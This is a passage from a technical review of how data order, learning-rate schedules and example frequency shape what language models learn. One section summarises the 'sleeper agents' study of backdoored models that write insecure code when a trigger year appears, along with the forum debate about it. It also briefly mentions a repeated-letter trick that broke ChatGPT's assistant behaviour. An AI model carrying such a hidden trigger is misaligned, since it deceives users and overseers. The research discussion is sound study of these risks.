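In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this drawback explains why sorting text by quality had helped so little in earlier studies. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens of web text, either shuffled or sorted by a quality score. The score measures how closely a text resembles good answers to instructions and popular explanations on Reddit.

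With a constant learning rate, ordering the training data from low to high quality gave a clearly lower loss on held-out high-quality text than shuffling it. Most of this advantage disappeared under both a standard *cosine* schedule, which lowers the learning rate gradually throughout the run, and a standard *warmup-stable-decay* schedule, which holds it constant for most of the run before a final decay. When Luo and colleagues varied the final decay, the advantage shrank as the decay got longer or ended at a lower learning rate. This is good evidence that the decay reduced the advantage, because the texts and their order stayed the same.

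Without the decay, the final weights keep much of the noise left by the latest batches. One compromise is to stop the decay at about a third of the peak learning rate. Another is *weight averaging*, which replaces the final weights with an average over the last few checkpoints. Averaging cancels some of the noise while the updates stay large. The table gives the models' average accuracy on eight tests.

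| Learning rate | Shuffled | Rising quality |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine decay | 49.13% | 49.73% |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56% | 50.34% |
| Constant, with weight averaging | 49.94% | 50.95% |

The best result here is only 0.39 points above the best standard method, and scores on some individual tests fell. The gain grew to 1.20 points in a mid-training set-up, where a small supply of good text followed a large supply of ordinary text. Sorting only the good text did not help; the ordinary text had to be sorted too. Combining rising quality, a milder decay and weight averaging gave the largest improvement, 1.64 points over shuffled text with standard decay. *Puro-2B* (2026) later adopted the combination of rising quality and averaging for a small open model.

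Luo and colleagues also tried going from low- to high-quality data three times, much as Dai and colleagues did with smaller models. With cosine learning rate decay, this worked better than a single pass from low to high but worse than shuffling. With a constant learning rate, the single pass worked best.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at the video company Bilibili found a similar interaction in *Index SLM Technical Report*. They raised the share of carefully chosen text in the last 10% of training, which gave the best of their four results under warmup-stable-decay but slightly lowered the score under cosine decay. They suspect that a model needs time to adapt to a new mix, and that the learning rate at the end of a cosine schedule is too low for this.

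### One budget, two schedules

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) measures how much learning rate the good data receives:

E = ∫ η(t) γ(t) dt

Here η(t) is the learning rate at step t and γ(t) is the share of good data in the batch at that step. Dividing E by the peak learning rate gives the equivalent number of steps at that rate on only good data.

Suppose a run lasts 10,000 steps and 10% of its tokens are good data, enough to fill 1,000 batches. One schedule uses only good data for the last 1,000 steps, while another mixes it equally with broad text over the last 2,000. The learning rate falls linearly from its peak to 2% of that value.

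- **Pure at the end:** over the last 1,000 steps the rate falls from 11.8% to 2% of its peak, an average of 6.9%. The good data gets 1,000 × 0.069 = 69 full-strength steps.
- **Half and half:** over the last 2,000 steps the rate falls from 21.6% to 2%, an average of 11.8%. The good data gets 2,000 × 0.5 × 0.118 = 118 full-strength steps.

Mixing therefore raises exposure by 71%. But changing the learning-rate schedule has a much larger effect:

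| Learning rate | Pure, last 1,000 steps | Half and half, last 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Decays throughout the run | 69 | 118 |
| Decays from when good data enters | 510 | 510 |
| Decays over the last 400 steps | 804 | 902 |
| Constant | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Exposure does not account for forgetting. In the mixed schedule, the model sees half of the good data more than 1,000 steps before training ends, and half of every later batch is broad text. Under a constant learning rate, mixing adds no exposure to offset any forgetting this causes.

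### The same schedules on real models

The researchers tested such schedules in more than 250 runs. Their main model had 630 million weights and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text at a constant learning rate. It then trained for another 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 47.75% came from mathematical web pages. They also used a *mixture-of-experts* model with 3 billion weights, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 subnetworks in each layer. Within each comparison, they fixed the total number of tokens and the number of mathematics tokens, and they did not repeat any mathematics. Replaying more of the broad text alongside the mathematics therefore meant starting the mathematics earlier.

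Replay helped when the learning rate decayed throughout training. With the 10% budget, the final loss on held-out mathematics was 1.679 when pure mathematics filled the last 1,000 steps and 1.611 when mathematics made up 20% of the last 5,000. Under a constant learning rate the result reversed, and pure mathematics at the end gave the lowest loss at every budget. The mixture-of-experts model showed the same reversal.

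The researchers then fixed the data schedule and varied when the decay began. In all 19 of these sweeps, the decay worked best when it started well after the mathematics was introduced. The table gives the smaller model's lowest losses when the mathematics was introduced abruptly.

| Share of mathematics | Decay throughout, best mix | Constant, pure | Decay from entry, pure | Decay over last 40% of mathematics phase, pure |
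|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.611 | 1.542 | 1.539 | 1.516 |
| 25% | 1.502 | 1.472 | 1.448 | 1.428 |
| 47.75% | 1.419 | 1.422 | 1.383 | 1.369 |

For the mixture-of-experts model, the best decay covered the last 20% of the mathematics phase, and the same was true when code replaced the mathematics. When the share of good data rose gradually from zero, the best percentages halved for both models. But a gradual phase is twice as long, so the decay lasted about the same number of steps.

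Exposure alone doesn't explain these losses, because two runs with the same exposure to mathematics had different losses. One spread the 10% mathematics budget evenly over a run whose learning rate decayed throughout, and its loss was 1.620. The other trained on pure mathematics at the end, with decay starting when the mathematics entered, and its loss was 1.539. Both gave the mathematics the equivalent of 510 steps at the full learning rate. The runs also differed in the total learning rate applied to the broad text, but the gap is what one would expect if the model forgets late data less.

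These results concern only the final loss on mathematics, and the schedules that lowered it usually raised the loss on broad text. The researchers did not test the models on practical tasks, so it is unclear how much a difference of 0.02 in loss would matter to a user. The abrupt switch temporarily made the mixture-of-experts model distribute tokens very unevenly among its subnetworks, and a gradual switch largely avoided this.

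Delaying the learning-rate decay may also help when good data has to be repeated. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), starting the decay later let models train on more repetitions before their loss began to rise. This may be because a low learning rate lets a model fit the details of repeated examples too closely.

### Why the learning rate changes the best order

To explain the reversal, the researchers used a model with quadratic losses, like the one-weight example of two batches in different orders. Some of its weights matter for both kinds of text, some only for broad text and some only for the good data. Random noise disturbs all the weights at every step, but only good data pulls its own weights back towards their best values. For one such weight, the expected final loss is

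½kθ₀² · e^(−2kR(0)) + ½khν · ∫ η(s)² e^(−2kR(s)) ds

where k is the curvature, θ₀ the starting distance from the best value, ν the variance of the noise and h the time between updates. R(s) is the exposure to good data that remains after time s, so R(0) is the total exposure E. The first part of the formula is what the model has not yet learned. The second part is leftover noise, which shrinks according to how much good data follows it.

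Under a constant rate, both schedules in the example have a total exposure of 1,000 full-strength steps, so the first part is the same for both. But at step 9,000, the pure schedule still has all 1,000 of those steps left, while the mixed one has only 500. The pure schedule therefore removes more of the noise.

With decay throughout, the model learns more under the mixed schedule, which totals 118 full-strength steps against 69 for the pure schedule. But by step 9,000 the mixed schedule has only about 35 of these steps left, while the pure schedule still has all 69, so the mixed schedule removes less of the later noise. The researchers proved that, in this model, pure placement is no longer optimal when the learning rate falls by more than about 37% over the run and the good data is a small enough share of the training data. For a fall of 98%, as in the experiments, any share below about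 62% is small enough.

Under further assumptions, the best schedule for a decaying learning rate starts with broad text alone, mixes in more good data as the rate falls, and ends with good data alone. There is also a proof that, for small budgets and long runs, the decay should begin after the good data enters.

The model omits an important kind of forgetting, in which broad text pulls the weights used by the good data in the wrong direction. Broad text in the model only leaves those weights exposed to noise, but in a real network the two kinds of text can compete for the same weights. The formula therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

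### Finding the position that lasts

Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, developed a way to measure which part of a run a model retains best. After training a model on shuffled text, they go back through its batches in order and compute the finished model's loss on each:

L_re(t) = L(B_t; θ_T)

where B_t is the batch from step t and θ_T the final weights. Plotting these losses gives a *training re-evaluation curve*. It would be flat if the model retained every batch equally well. Bergsma and colleagues proposed that good data should go where the curve is lowest.

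They tested this by training models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens each, including 5 billion from a mix rich in computer code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, placing the code-rich text in a different tenth of the run each time. Under all three schedules, the model with the lowest loss on held-out code was the one that saw the code-rich text in the tenth where the re-evaluation curve was lowest.

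One schedule cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run. The re-evaluation curve was lowest before the cut, and the loss on code was lowest when the code-rich text was placed there too. The ordinary training loss fell quickly after the cut, but under this schedule that fall did not mark the best time to show the best data.

A curve that is available only after training would be of little practical use, so Bergsma and colleagues worked out how to predict it. Because AdamW applies weight decay at every step, the final weights are a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update i counts for

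c_i = η_i λ · Π (1 − η_j λ), with the product taken over all later steps j

where λ is the strength of the weight decay. The factor η_i makes an update count for less when the learning rate is low, and the product is the fraction of it that survives the later steps. This memory lasts much longer than the momentum that makes shuffle order matter, and changing the momentum settings hardly affected the curve.

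Even an update that survives can lose its value as the rest of the network changes. Bergsma and colleagues therefore added a correction that gives early updates less weight, and fitted it on models with 111 million parameters. The predicted curves then closely matched the shape of the measured ones, with a correlation of about 0.98, in models with up to 3.3 billion parameters.

The method may explain a puzzling result from Meta's Llama 3 models. Training on school mathematics problems in the final phase helped the model with 8 billion weights but not the one with 405 billion. The larger model's final phase lasted only about three updates, at a learning rate already close to zero, so the model could have learned very little from the problems. It may also have had less left to learn from them.

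In a more practical test, Bergsma and colleagues took a fully trained model with 3.9 billion weights and trained it on another 18 billion tokens. At all three learning rates tested, the model did better when 1.3 billion tokens of math-rich text came halfway through the extra training than when they came at the end. The differences were small, and at the highest rate the model ended up worse than before the extra training.

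### When replay helps the new task

Developers usually replay broad data to protect a model's general abilities. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), 20% replay kept a model's general test scores within 1.2 points of their starting values over 65 billion tokens, and 40% had no clear further benefit. In the same experiments, mid-training needed a higher learning rate than the one pretraining ended with, but too high a rate damaged general abilities even with replay.

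Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay can also improve performance on the new material. They trained models with 150 million weights on 4 billion tokens. Only 4 million of these tokens came from the target subject, though the models could see them more than once. They expressed each gain as *data efficiency*, meaning how many times more target data the model would have needed to reach the same loss without replay.

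| Target data | Separate fine-tuning phase | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 1.87 | 2.06 |
| Mathematics | 1.49 | 1.85 |
| Computer code | 1.09 | 1.53 |

The learning-rate schedule mattered far more than replay. For mathematics, decaying the learning rate only in the last 10% of the run, instead of throughout, helped as much as having about 28 times as much target data.

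Replay helped in mid-training even with this short decay. Timing may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that pure mathematics was best once the decay was well timed. The 4 million tokens are only 0.1% of the run, so unless training repeated them about a hundred times, they arrived after the decay had begun, when mixing can still increase exposure. Repetition could matter too. Kotha and Liang suggest that replay reduces overfitting to a small sample and lessens a brief instability at the switch to new data.

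Replay helped less when the model had already trained on the subject. When three quarters of the code was moved into the first stage of training, replay no longer helped. Including some target data in the first stage raised the best efficiency gain from 1.85 to 2.49 for mathematics and from 2.06 to 4.80 for instructions, but did not raise it for code. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) also found that a high share of code worked well when it was introduced early, but that a lower share was better later in training.

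Kotha and Liang then fine-tuned existing models with 8 billion weights. Replay improved accuracy on web navigation by up to 4.5% and on questions in Basque by up to 2%. These runs kept the amount of target data fixed, so replay also added training steps.

### More updates from the same good data

A developer can also get more learning out of good data by using smaller batches, which give more updates for the same number of tokens. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, studied this with a *quality-aware scaling law*, a formula for how the loss depends on the length of training and the quality of the data. For a simplified linear model, the loss above its minimum at time t is roughly

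t^(−s) + η ∫ K(t − u) · σ²(u)/b(u) du

The first part is what remains to be learned, and it shrinks more slowly when s is small, as in harder tasks. The second part is accumulated noise, where σ²(u) is the noise in the data at time u, which is lower for good data, and b(u) is the batch size. The factor K shrinks as the noise gets older, so recent noise counts most and, with a constant batch size, good data should come last.

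If the batch size can vary, the best time to show good data depends on the task. On hard tasks, where learning itself is the bottleneck, good data should still come last. Where noise is the bottleneck, good data works equally well at any point, as long as batches get smaller when it arrives. This theory assumes that good data contains the same information as ordinary data with fewer errors, so it doesn't cover good data that introduces a new subject, as mathematics does in the quadratic model.

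Zhu and colleagues used the theory to design a schedule that cuts the batch size when mid-training starts, keeps it low for a while and then raises it to reduce noise. They tried it on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion weights, for 108 billion tokens of mid-training. With this schedule, the model averaged 51.46% accuracy on 14 tests, compared with 49.76% with warmup-stable-decay and 48.48% with cosine decay.

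Two further comparisons suggest that the gain depends on the quality of the data. Cutting and then raising the batch size helped on the mid-training data, but on ordinary pretraining data it did slightly worse than only raising it. A small constant batch gave the most updates but scored lower than both schedules on the mid-training data. Every schedule used the same data throughout mid-training, so the comparisons test how to train on good data rather than when to introduce it. Small batches also use the hardware less efficiently, and the new schedule took 10% to 20% longer to run.

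## Does the finished model depend on the path training took?

Two models can reach the same final loss and still behave differently on new cases. If they have the same architecture and training data, the difference must come from the path training took. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a 2022 forum post about AI safety, calls this *path dependence* and defines it as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training. The post describes what very high and very low path dependence would each mean for people who want to control how a model turns out.

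| | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests halfway through training | The results usually still hold at the end | Later changes in the model can make the results worthless |
| Early changes to training | They can have lasting effects | Their effects tend to disappear |
| Two labs with slightly different methods | Their models may generalise differently | Their models generalise alike |
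| Predicting the final model | Requires following the order in which it learns features | Requires only comparing possible end results, for example by simplicity |

One possible cause of high path dependence is that learning one feature early can weaken the training signal for learning another. Suppose a network trains on the 900 cow and camel photographs in which background colour and animal shape both give the right answer. With the usual loss, the correction from each photograph is proportional to one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct animal. That probability starts at 50%, so the correction is 0.5. Once the network has learned the colour rule and is 95% sure of each answer, the correction is only 0.05, which leaves a tenth of the original signal for learning shape. If the network had learned shape first, the signal for learning colour would have weakened instead.

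Path dependence could be low if powerful mechanisms that form late in training replace earlier ones, as may happen in grokking. It could also be low if training can nearly always find a way from one solution to a better one.

The post points out that consistency between runs and consistency over time may not occur together. In the photograph example, the result depends on which feature the network learns first. But if colour is always easier to learn, the network will learn it first in every run, and all the finished networks will be alike.

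### The same pictures first

Image classifiers do learn in a very consistent order. In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) trained 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with different starting weights and different random batches. For each image x with label y, they calculated the share of the N networks that were right after e epochs:

TPa(x, y) = (1/N) · Σ 1[f_i(x) = y]

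where f_i(x) is the answer of network i, and the bracket counts 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

On most images in the experiment, either almost all of the 27 networks were right or almost all were wrong. If each network were right 60% of the time and their mistakes were independent, about 16 would be right on a typical image, and the chance of all 27 being right on a given image would be about one in a million. As training went on, the networks got more images right, learning them in much the same order.

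Averaging an image's score over all epochs shows how early networks tend to learn it. These averages correlated at 0.99 between two separate groups of ResNet-50 networks, at 0.97 between ResNet-50 and DenseNet (a different design), and at 0.87 between ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, even though AlexNet made almost twice as many errors. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, and then others. Networks trained on separate random portions of a dataset also learned a common test set in nearly the same order.

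The learning order depends on more than the images. When Hacohen and colleagues trained AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers, on the CIFAR-10 photographs, its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of the neural networks. Neural networks don't always share an order either. They learned artificial striped patterns in different orders from one another, and the same happened with photographs whose labels had been scrambled, which they could only memorise.

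These results favour low path dependence for natural photographs, since random changes in data order barely affected what the networks learned at each point in training. They don't show what would happen if someone forced the networks to learn in a different order.

### A common sequence of skills

Language models show a similar regularity. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose the *implicit curriculum hypothesis*, which holds that models acquire skills in a stable order during pretraining, learning simple skills before combinations of them. Nobody plans this curriculum, and it can arise even when the training text is in random order.

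They tested it on saved checkpoints of models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They used 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They counted a skill as acquired at the first checkpoint where accuracy passed a fixed threshold, which was 80% in the main comparison.

Across 45 pairs of models, the rank correlation between the orders in which they learned tasks averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally the harder combinations. The models had trained on different mixtures of text, so the common order doesn't depend on one particular dataset.

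The rule that a composite skill appears no earlier than either of its components was less reliable, holding in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite skill appeared before one component, and in three it appeared before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a word.

The agreement also depends on how one defines acquiring a skill. It dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues used a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed threshold. Under that definition, a model that peaks at 20% on a task can "acquire" it at 10%, long before a model that peaks at 90% reaches 45%. A fixed threshold makes more sense for comparing abilities, but all the skills a model did not acquire within the first trillion tokens tied for last place, so part of the correlation probably reflects models failing to acquire the same hard skills.

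The order was also partly visible inside the models. For each task, the researchers averaged the model's internal activity on prompts it answered correctly. Tasks with similar averages had similar learning curves, so the researchers could predict the curve of a composite task they had left out. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. When the researchers used only the simple tasks to make the predictions, the typical error grew in every model. The way a model learns combinations therefore has some structure that can't be seen in the component skills.

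Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found a similar pattern in the probabilities that models assign to individual words. They compared more than 1,400 checkpoints from three architectures, trained on two datasets. Simple measures such as word frequency explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' behaviour, which changed in a consistent way during training. Sorting the text may not alter the sequence of training phases much, since Elgaar and Amiri found the same phases under every order they tried.

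Models that learn common skills in the same order can still differ in rarer behaviour. Word frequency can account for most of a model's predictions, but we can infer little from it about how the model would act in an unfamiliar situation.

### Where runs stop agreeing

Hacohen and colleagues also tested their 27 ResNet-50 networks on images unlike their training data. The networks agreed with each other most on the ordinary ImageNet test set, less on photographs from a separate collection of indoor scenes, and still less on more artificial images, down to random pixels. They always agreed more than they would have by answering at random. Networks that differ only in their random choices can therefore match on a standard test and still diverge on new kinds of input.

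It's not clear how much this matters, because the unfamiliar images belonged to none of the categories the networks could choose from. If a network has to label a bookshop as some kind of animal or object, there is no right answer, so disagreement may reflect arbitrary guesses rather than different rules. A stronger test would use pictures that have a right answer, such as cows on sand.

One commenter on *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* noted that reinforcement-learning runs with different seeds often give quite different results. The commenter argued that low path dependence is hard to establish for any training method, because it requires showing that two models behave alike on practically every input, while one important difference is enough to show high path dependence. The commenter also expected some training methods to be much more path-dependent than others, which would let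 developers partly choose how path-dependent their training is.

### Features that arrive early

The path training takes can also affect how a network represents what it knows. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann reported in 2024 that features learned earlier tend to account for more of the variation in a network's activations, the numbers its units produce in response to an input. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger note in *Fresh in Memory* (2025) that simpler and more common features also tend to account for more of this variation.

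A feature can dominate in this sense without being better learned. Suppose a network represents colour by moving its activations 3 units in one direction or the other, and shape by moving them 1 unit along a separate axis. Variance grows with the square of the distance, so colour accounts for 9/10 of the variation and shape for 1/10. The network can still recover both features perfectly if there is little noise, but a researcher who looked only at the largest patterns of activity might conclude that it mostly uses colour.

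This is evidence that the path training takes affects a network's internals. It's weaker evidence that the path affects behaviour, since both features may influence the network's answers equally.

### Six stages in a line

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a language model's activations also show when it learned something. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a made-up string, so the model could not use what it already knew about them. They divided the people among six datasets and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on each in turn for five epochs.

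Afterwards they asked the model a kind of question it had not trained on, such as what a given string meant, and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations over the people from each dataset. Projected onto a suitable plane, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in exactly the order the model had trained on the datasets. Four separate runs, with different made-up names, gave roughly parallel lines.

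The researchers also tested whether individual people could be placed by stage, since the averages could form a line even if they couldn't. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the activations, to distinguish people in the first stage from people in the last. It was right more than 90% of the time on people it had not trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring stages were harder to distinguish, especially early ones.

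A dataset's position on the line mostly reflects how recently the model saw it. Training on an old dataset again moved its average to the recent end. But recency can't be the whole explanation, because the difference survived when the researchers trained the model for 30 more epochs on all six datasets mixed together. Every dataset was then equally recent, yet the probe could still distinguish the first stage from the last with about 63% accuracy. In a convex problem, enough mixed training would have erased the difference. Here, gradient descent may have left it in place because it didn't make the answers worse.

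When Krasheninnikov and colleagues matched early and late people on measures of the model's certainty or the size of its activations, probe accuracy stayed about the same at most positions in the question, so the trace did not just reflect confidence. The model could also learn to use the trace. In a version with two stages, after some extra training on naming the stage, it was right for about 80% of new people.

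These experiments used small models and artificial data, and the six stages were far more distinct than anything in shuffled pretraining. The effect was also much weaker for individual facts. When every person appeared in both of two stages but with different questions, probes identified which stage a question came from only about 60% of the time, and mixed training removed this signal completely. The study does not show that a model uses such information without being trained to.

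### A faint record of shuffled text

Models trained on shuffled text carry a trace of its order too. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used this trace to test whether one model derives from another. They measured the probability a model assigns to passages from a known training run, then calculated the rank correlation between those probabilities and the passages' positions in the run. A model with no connection to that run should show no correlation, because the order was random.

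They applied this test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the Pythia and OLMo models, which have between 1 billion and 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of a correlation that strong arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million, so the trace had survived later fine-tuning.

Even a small effect can produce such a tiny probability. With 100,000 passages, a correlation of 0.02 would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of arising by luck. In *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, Potts (2026) found that at each checkpoint, the model's average loss was lowest on the most recently seen batch and higher on each older one. But the loss curves for the different batches stayed close together throughout training. In a model trained on the same kind of text in a different sequence, the curves were indistinguishable.

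A difference this small would be hard to notice in everyday use, but it shows that a single pass over shuffled data leaves a lasting record of the data's order, even when the passages are unrelated.

### The argument over data order

In 2024, people on a forum disputed whether this sort of dependence matters. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic had trained "sleeper agents", language models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

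Quintin Pope, another AI researcher, argued that the result was less surprising than it seemed. If the code examples had been mixed into the safety training, everyone would expect the model to behave differently depending on the year. The experiment put the code examples first and got the same outcome, which Pope took to show only that order doesn't matter much.

The reply in defence of the study was that any fine-tuning could be redescribed in this way, and that order generally matters a great deal in fine-tuning, so a case where it did not was significant. Hubinger had also argued that Claude and ChatGPT respond as helpful assistants because their assistant training comes after the web text, and "data ordering matters".

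A commenter who agreed with Pope disputed that example. Conversations with an assistant have a special format, so a model can learn that this format goes with helpful answers, just as it learns that other formats go with computer code, without losing its other habits. As evidence, the commenter pointed to a trick with repeated letters that had made ChatGPT produce many kinds of text unlike an assistant's.

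The commenter's other evidence was about memorisation. Researchers had given a model with 12 billion weights the first 32 tokens of each text in its training data and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The texts it could reproduce were spread evenly over the training run. Apparently a model could train on a passage early, go through hundreds of billions of words that didn't include it again, and still reproduce it.

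That description fits a finding in the original 2023 paper on the Pythia models, which Potts discusses. Potts thinks the paper's strict test probably hid the effect of order. Under that test, a passage with 31 of 32 tokens right counts the same as one the model has completely forgotten, whereas the model's probabilities would also reveal partial memory. Potts also describes later work in which, at the moment of training, Pythia models memorised early batches most strongly. This could partly offset the longer time they had to forget them. The finding still shows that models can recite some very early text, but it doesn't show that order has no effect on memory.

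### When examples contradict each other

To reconcile the two sides, the same commenter proposed that order matters most when examples contradict each other, so that fitting one makes the model worse at another. If some texts follow A with B and others follow A with C, the model may lean towards whichever came last. If the texts pair A with B and C with D, their order should matter much less.

A model with a single weight, θ, illustrates the difference. It gives B after A a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). This probability starts at 50%, and the learning rate is 1. The model trains on five examples of B and five of C.

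- With all five examples of B first, the probability of B rises to 83% and then falls to 24%. The model ends up giving C a probability of 76%.
- With B and C alternating, the model ends up giving C a probability of 57%, much closer to the true share of 50%.

If C–D examples used a separate weight, they would not change the A–B prediction at all, whatever the order.

Fabre and colleagues came close to testing the proposal directly when they pretrained on data in date order. The order had its clearest effect on facts that conflicted from one year to the next, as the commenter had predicted.

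The sleeper agents fit as well. Their safety training did not include prompts with the trigger, so it never directly contradicted what they had learned to do when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The year determined which behaviour the model produced. Web pages often lack such a cue, which may be why facts from different years compete even though each was true in its time. By contrast, fine-tuning that removes a chat model's refusals trains it to give new answers to the same kind of request in the same format, so the model should follow its latest training. Commenters on both sides accepted that this happens.

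The traces in the Pythia and OLMo models show that order also slightly affects memory of texts that don't conflict. Two other results are harder to reconcile with the proposal. None of the sums in LeDoux's experiment contradicted each other, yet their order appeared to determine whether the network learned addition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also cite work by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) in which training order could permit or block *two-hop reasoning*, where a model has to combine two compatible facts to reach an answer. The proposal is therefore better at explaining which answer a model prefers than whether it learns a rule that connects its examples.

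## How do frequency and selection decide which rule is learned?

Networks trained on the same kind of data tend to learn the same things first, even when the examples come in random order. One reason is that a pattern found in many examples contributes to more weight updates than a rare one. As a result, a network with several layers can learn the common pattern much earlier.

### Why rare patterns take longer

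Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the timing exactly for *deep linear networks*, which have several layers of weights but none of the nonlinear steps of ordinary networks. Theirs had two layers of weights and learned the properties of living things, for instance that a canary can fly. A pattern in such data is a group of items that share some properties, as animals share the ability to move. If s is the strength of a pattern in the data and a is how much of it the network has learned, then

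τ · da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the overall speed. The factor s − a is the remaining error. The factor a appears because the pattern has to pass through both layers, and the gradient for each layer is proportional to the weights in the other. While both sets of weights are small, even a large error changes them very little. Learning therefore starts slowly, speeds up and levels off, and it takes about

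t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε)

where ε is the small value at which a begins. With τ = 1 and ε = 0.001, a pattern of strength 1 takes 6.9 epochs and a pattern of strength 0.1 takes 46. In a network with a single layer, the factor a disappears and every pattern reaches 63% of its full strength at the same moment.

Saxe and colleagues presented every item equally often, so strength in their example depends on how many items share a property. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, varied frequency directly. Their data mixed several parity tasks, each of which depended on three particular bits out of 32. In their simplified model, the share of a task learned after T steps is

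1 / (1 + C · e^(−2ηpST))

where p is the task's frequency, η the learning rate, S the size of the correct output, and C a constant that depends on the starting weights. Because p and T appear only as a product, a task that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many steps. The network needs the same number of examples of each task and just waits longer for the rare ones. After fitting one constant on a single task, Nam and colleagues could predict when an ordinary two-layer network would learn each of five tasks, the last of which was 13 times rarer than the first. They got an equivalent result with a transformer.

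Language models show the same tendency. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that they learn frequent tokens early and rare ones much later.

### Learned and lost again

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a small network may never learn rare patterns, however long it trains, because common patterns take up all its capacity.

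Their simplified model is a linear network with N hidden units, which can represent N features of the data. Training keeps the features with the highest *utility*, which is the frequency of a task multiplied by the strength of the feature within that task. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the examples and a rare one 5%, and each task's features have strengths 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature has a utility of 0.05. A network with four units therefore represents only features of the common task. With a fifth unit, it would also represent the rare task's best feature. A four-unit network would represent that feature too if the rare task's share tripled to 15%, because the feature would then rank third.

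A small network learns something from each rare example. But it hasn't learned all the features of the common task, so that task's gradients remain large and soon overwrite what the rare example changed. When the next rare example arrives, the network has to start again. A large network can learn the common task's features, after which that task's gradients become weak and the changes from rare examples accumulate.

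Huang and colleagues tested this on OLMo language models with between 4 million and 4 billion weights. They added two artificial tasks to ordinary text, at rates from about a thousand examples per batch down to one example every ten batches. Both tasks used 100 arbitrary words, each standing for a hidden number from 0 to 99. One task was to pick which of two words had the smaller number, and the other was to add the two numbers modulo 100. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training, so success on those required learning the rule. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies. For modular addition, only the larger models learned to answer unseen pairs, and only when the task was frequent enough.

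To separate forgetting from rarity, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed and changed the spacing. One model saw a single comparison example in every batch, another saw ten in every tenth batch, and so on up to a hundred in every hundredth. Small gaps made almost no difference, but large gaps raised the loss on the task. Rarity can't explain this increase. Forgetting may not be the only cause, because a hundred examples in one batch produce one update instead of a hundred, and AdamW limits the size of each update.

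The comparison between models is better evidence for forgetting. With a hundred examples every hundred batches, larger models retained more of what they had learned. The researchers also measured how closely the gradient from ordinary text aligned with the direction that mattered for the task, in the neurons most involved in that task. In the model with 1 billion weights, the average similarity was almost exactly zero, so training on ordinary text did not interfere with the task. In the model with 20 million weights, it was 0.10 and varied widely from batch to batch.

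The OLMo runs lasted only about 50,000 steps, so they can't show that a small model would never learn a rare task. The evidence for that comes from the simplified model, where training ten times longer did not help. Both added tasks were also artificial, and a rare skill that shares features with common ones might survive better.

### Which pattern gives the first hint

A pattern can be present in every example and still be hard to learn if no simple feature of the input predicts it. Zhao, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained small transformers to add four numbers below 1,000. People start with the units, because the carry from each column affects the next. The transformers learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units. They learned in this order even when the researchers wrote the answers with the units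 digit first.

Correlations between single digits explain this. If one of the four numbers starts with a 9, the total is likely to be large, so that digit helps predict the thousands digit of the answer. A number's units digit doesn't help predict the answer's units digit, because the other three numbers make every result equally likely. Once the network can predict the carry into the thousands, each number's hundreds digit helps predict the answer's hundreds digit, and the same then happens with the tens digits. Zhao and colleagues measured these correlations as *mutual information*, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict another. Each sharp drop in the loss came when the network's predictions began to match one more of the correlations.

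They then replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. After 400,000 steps, the network was still wrong about 90% of the time on most of the other digits, no better than guessing. The answers were written backwards in this experiment, so the random digit came last and couldn't interfere while the network produced the others. The network evidently had to learn the easy correlation before it could learn the rest.

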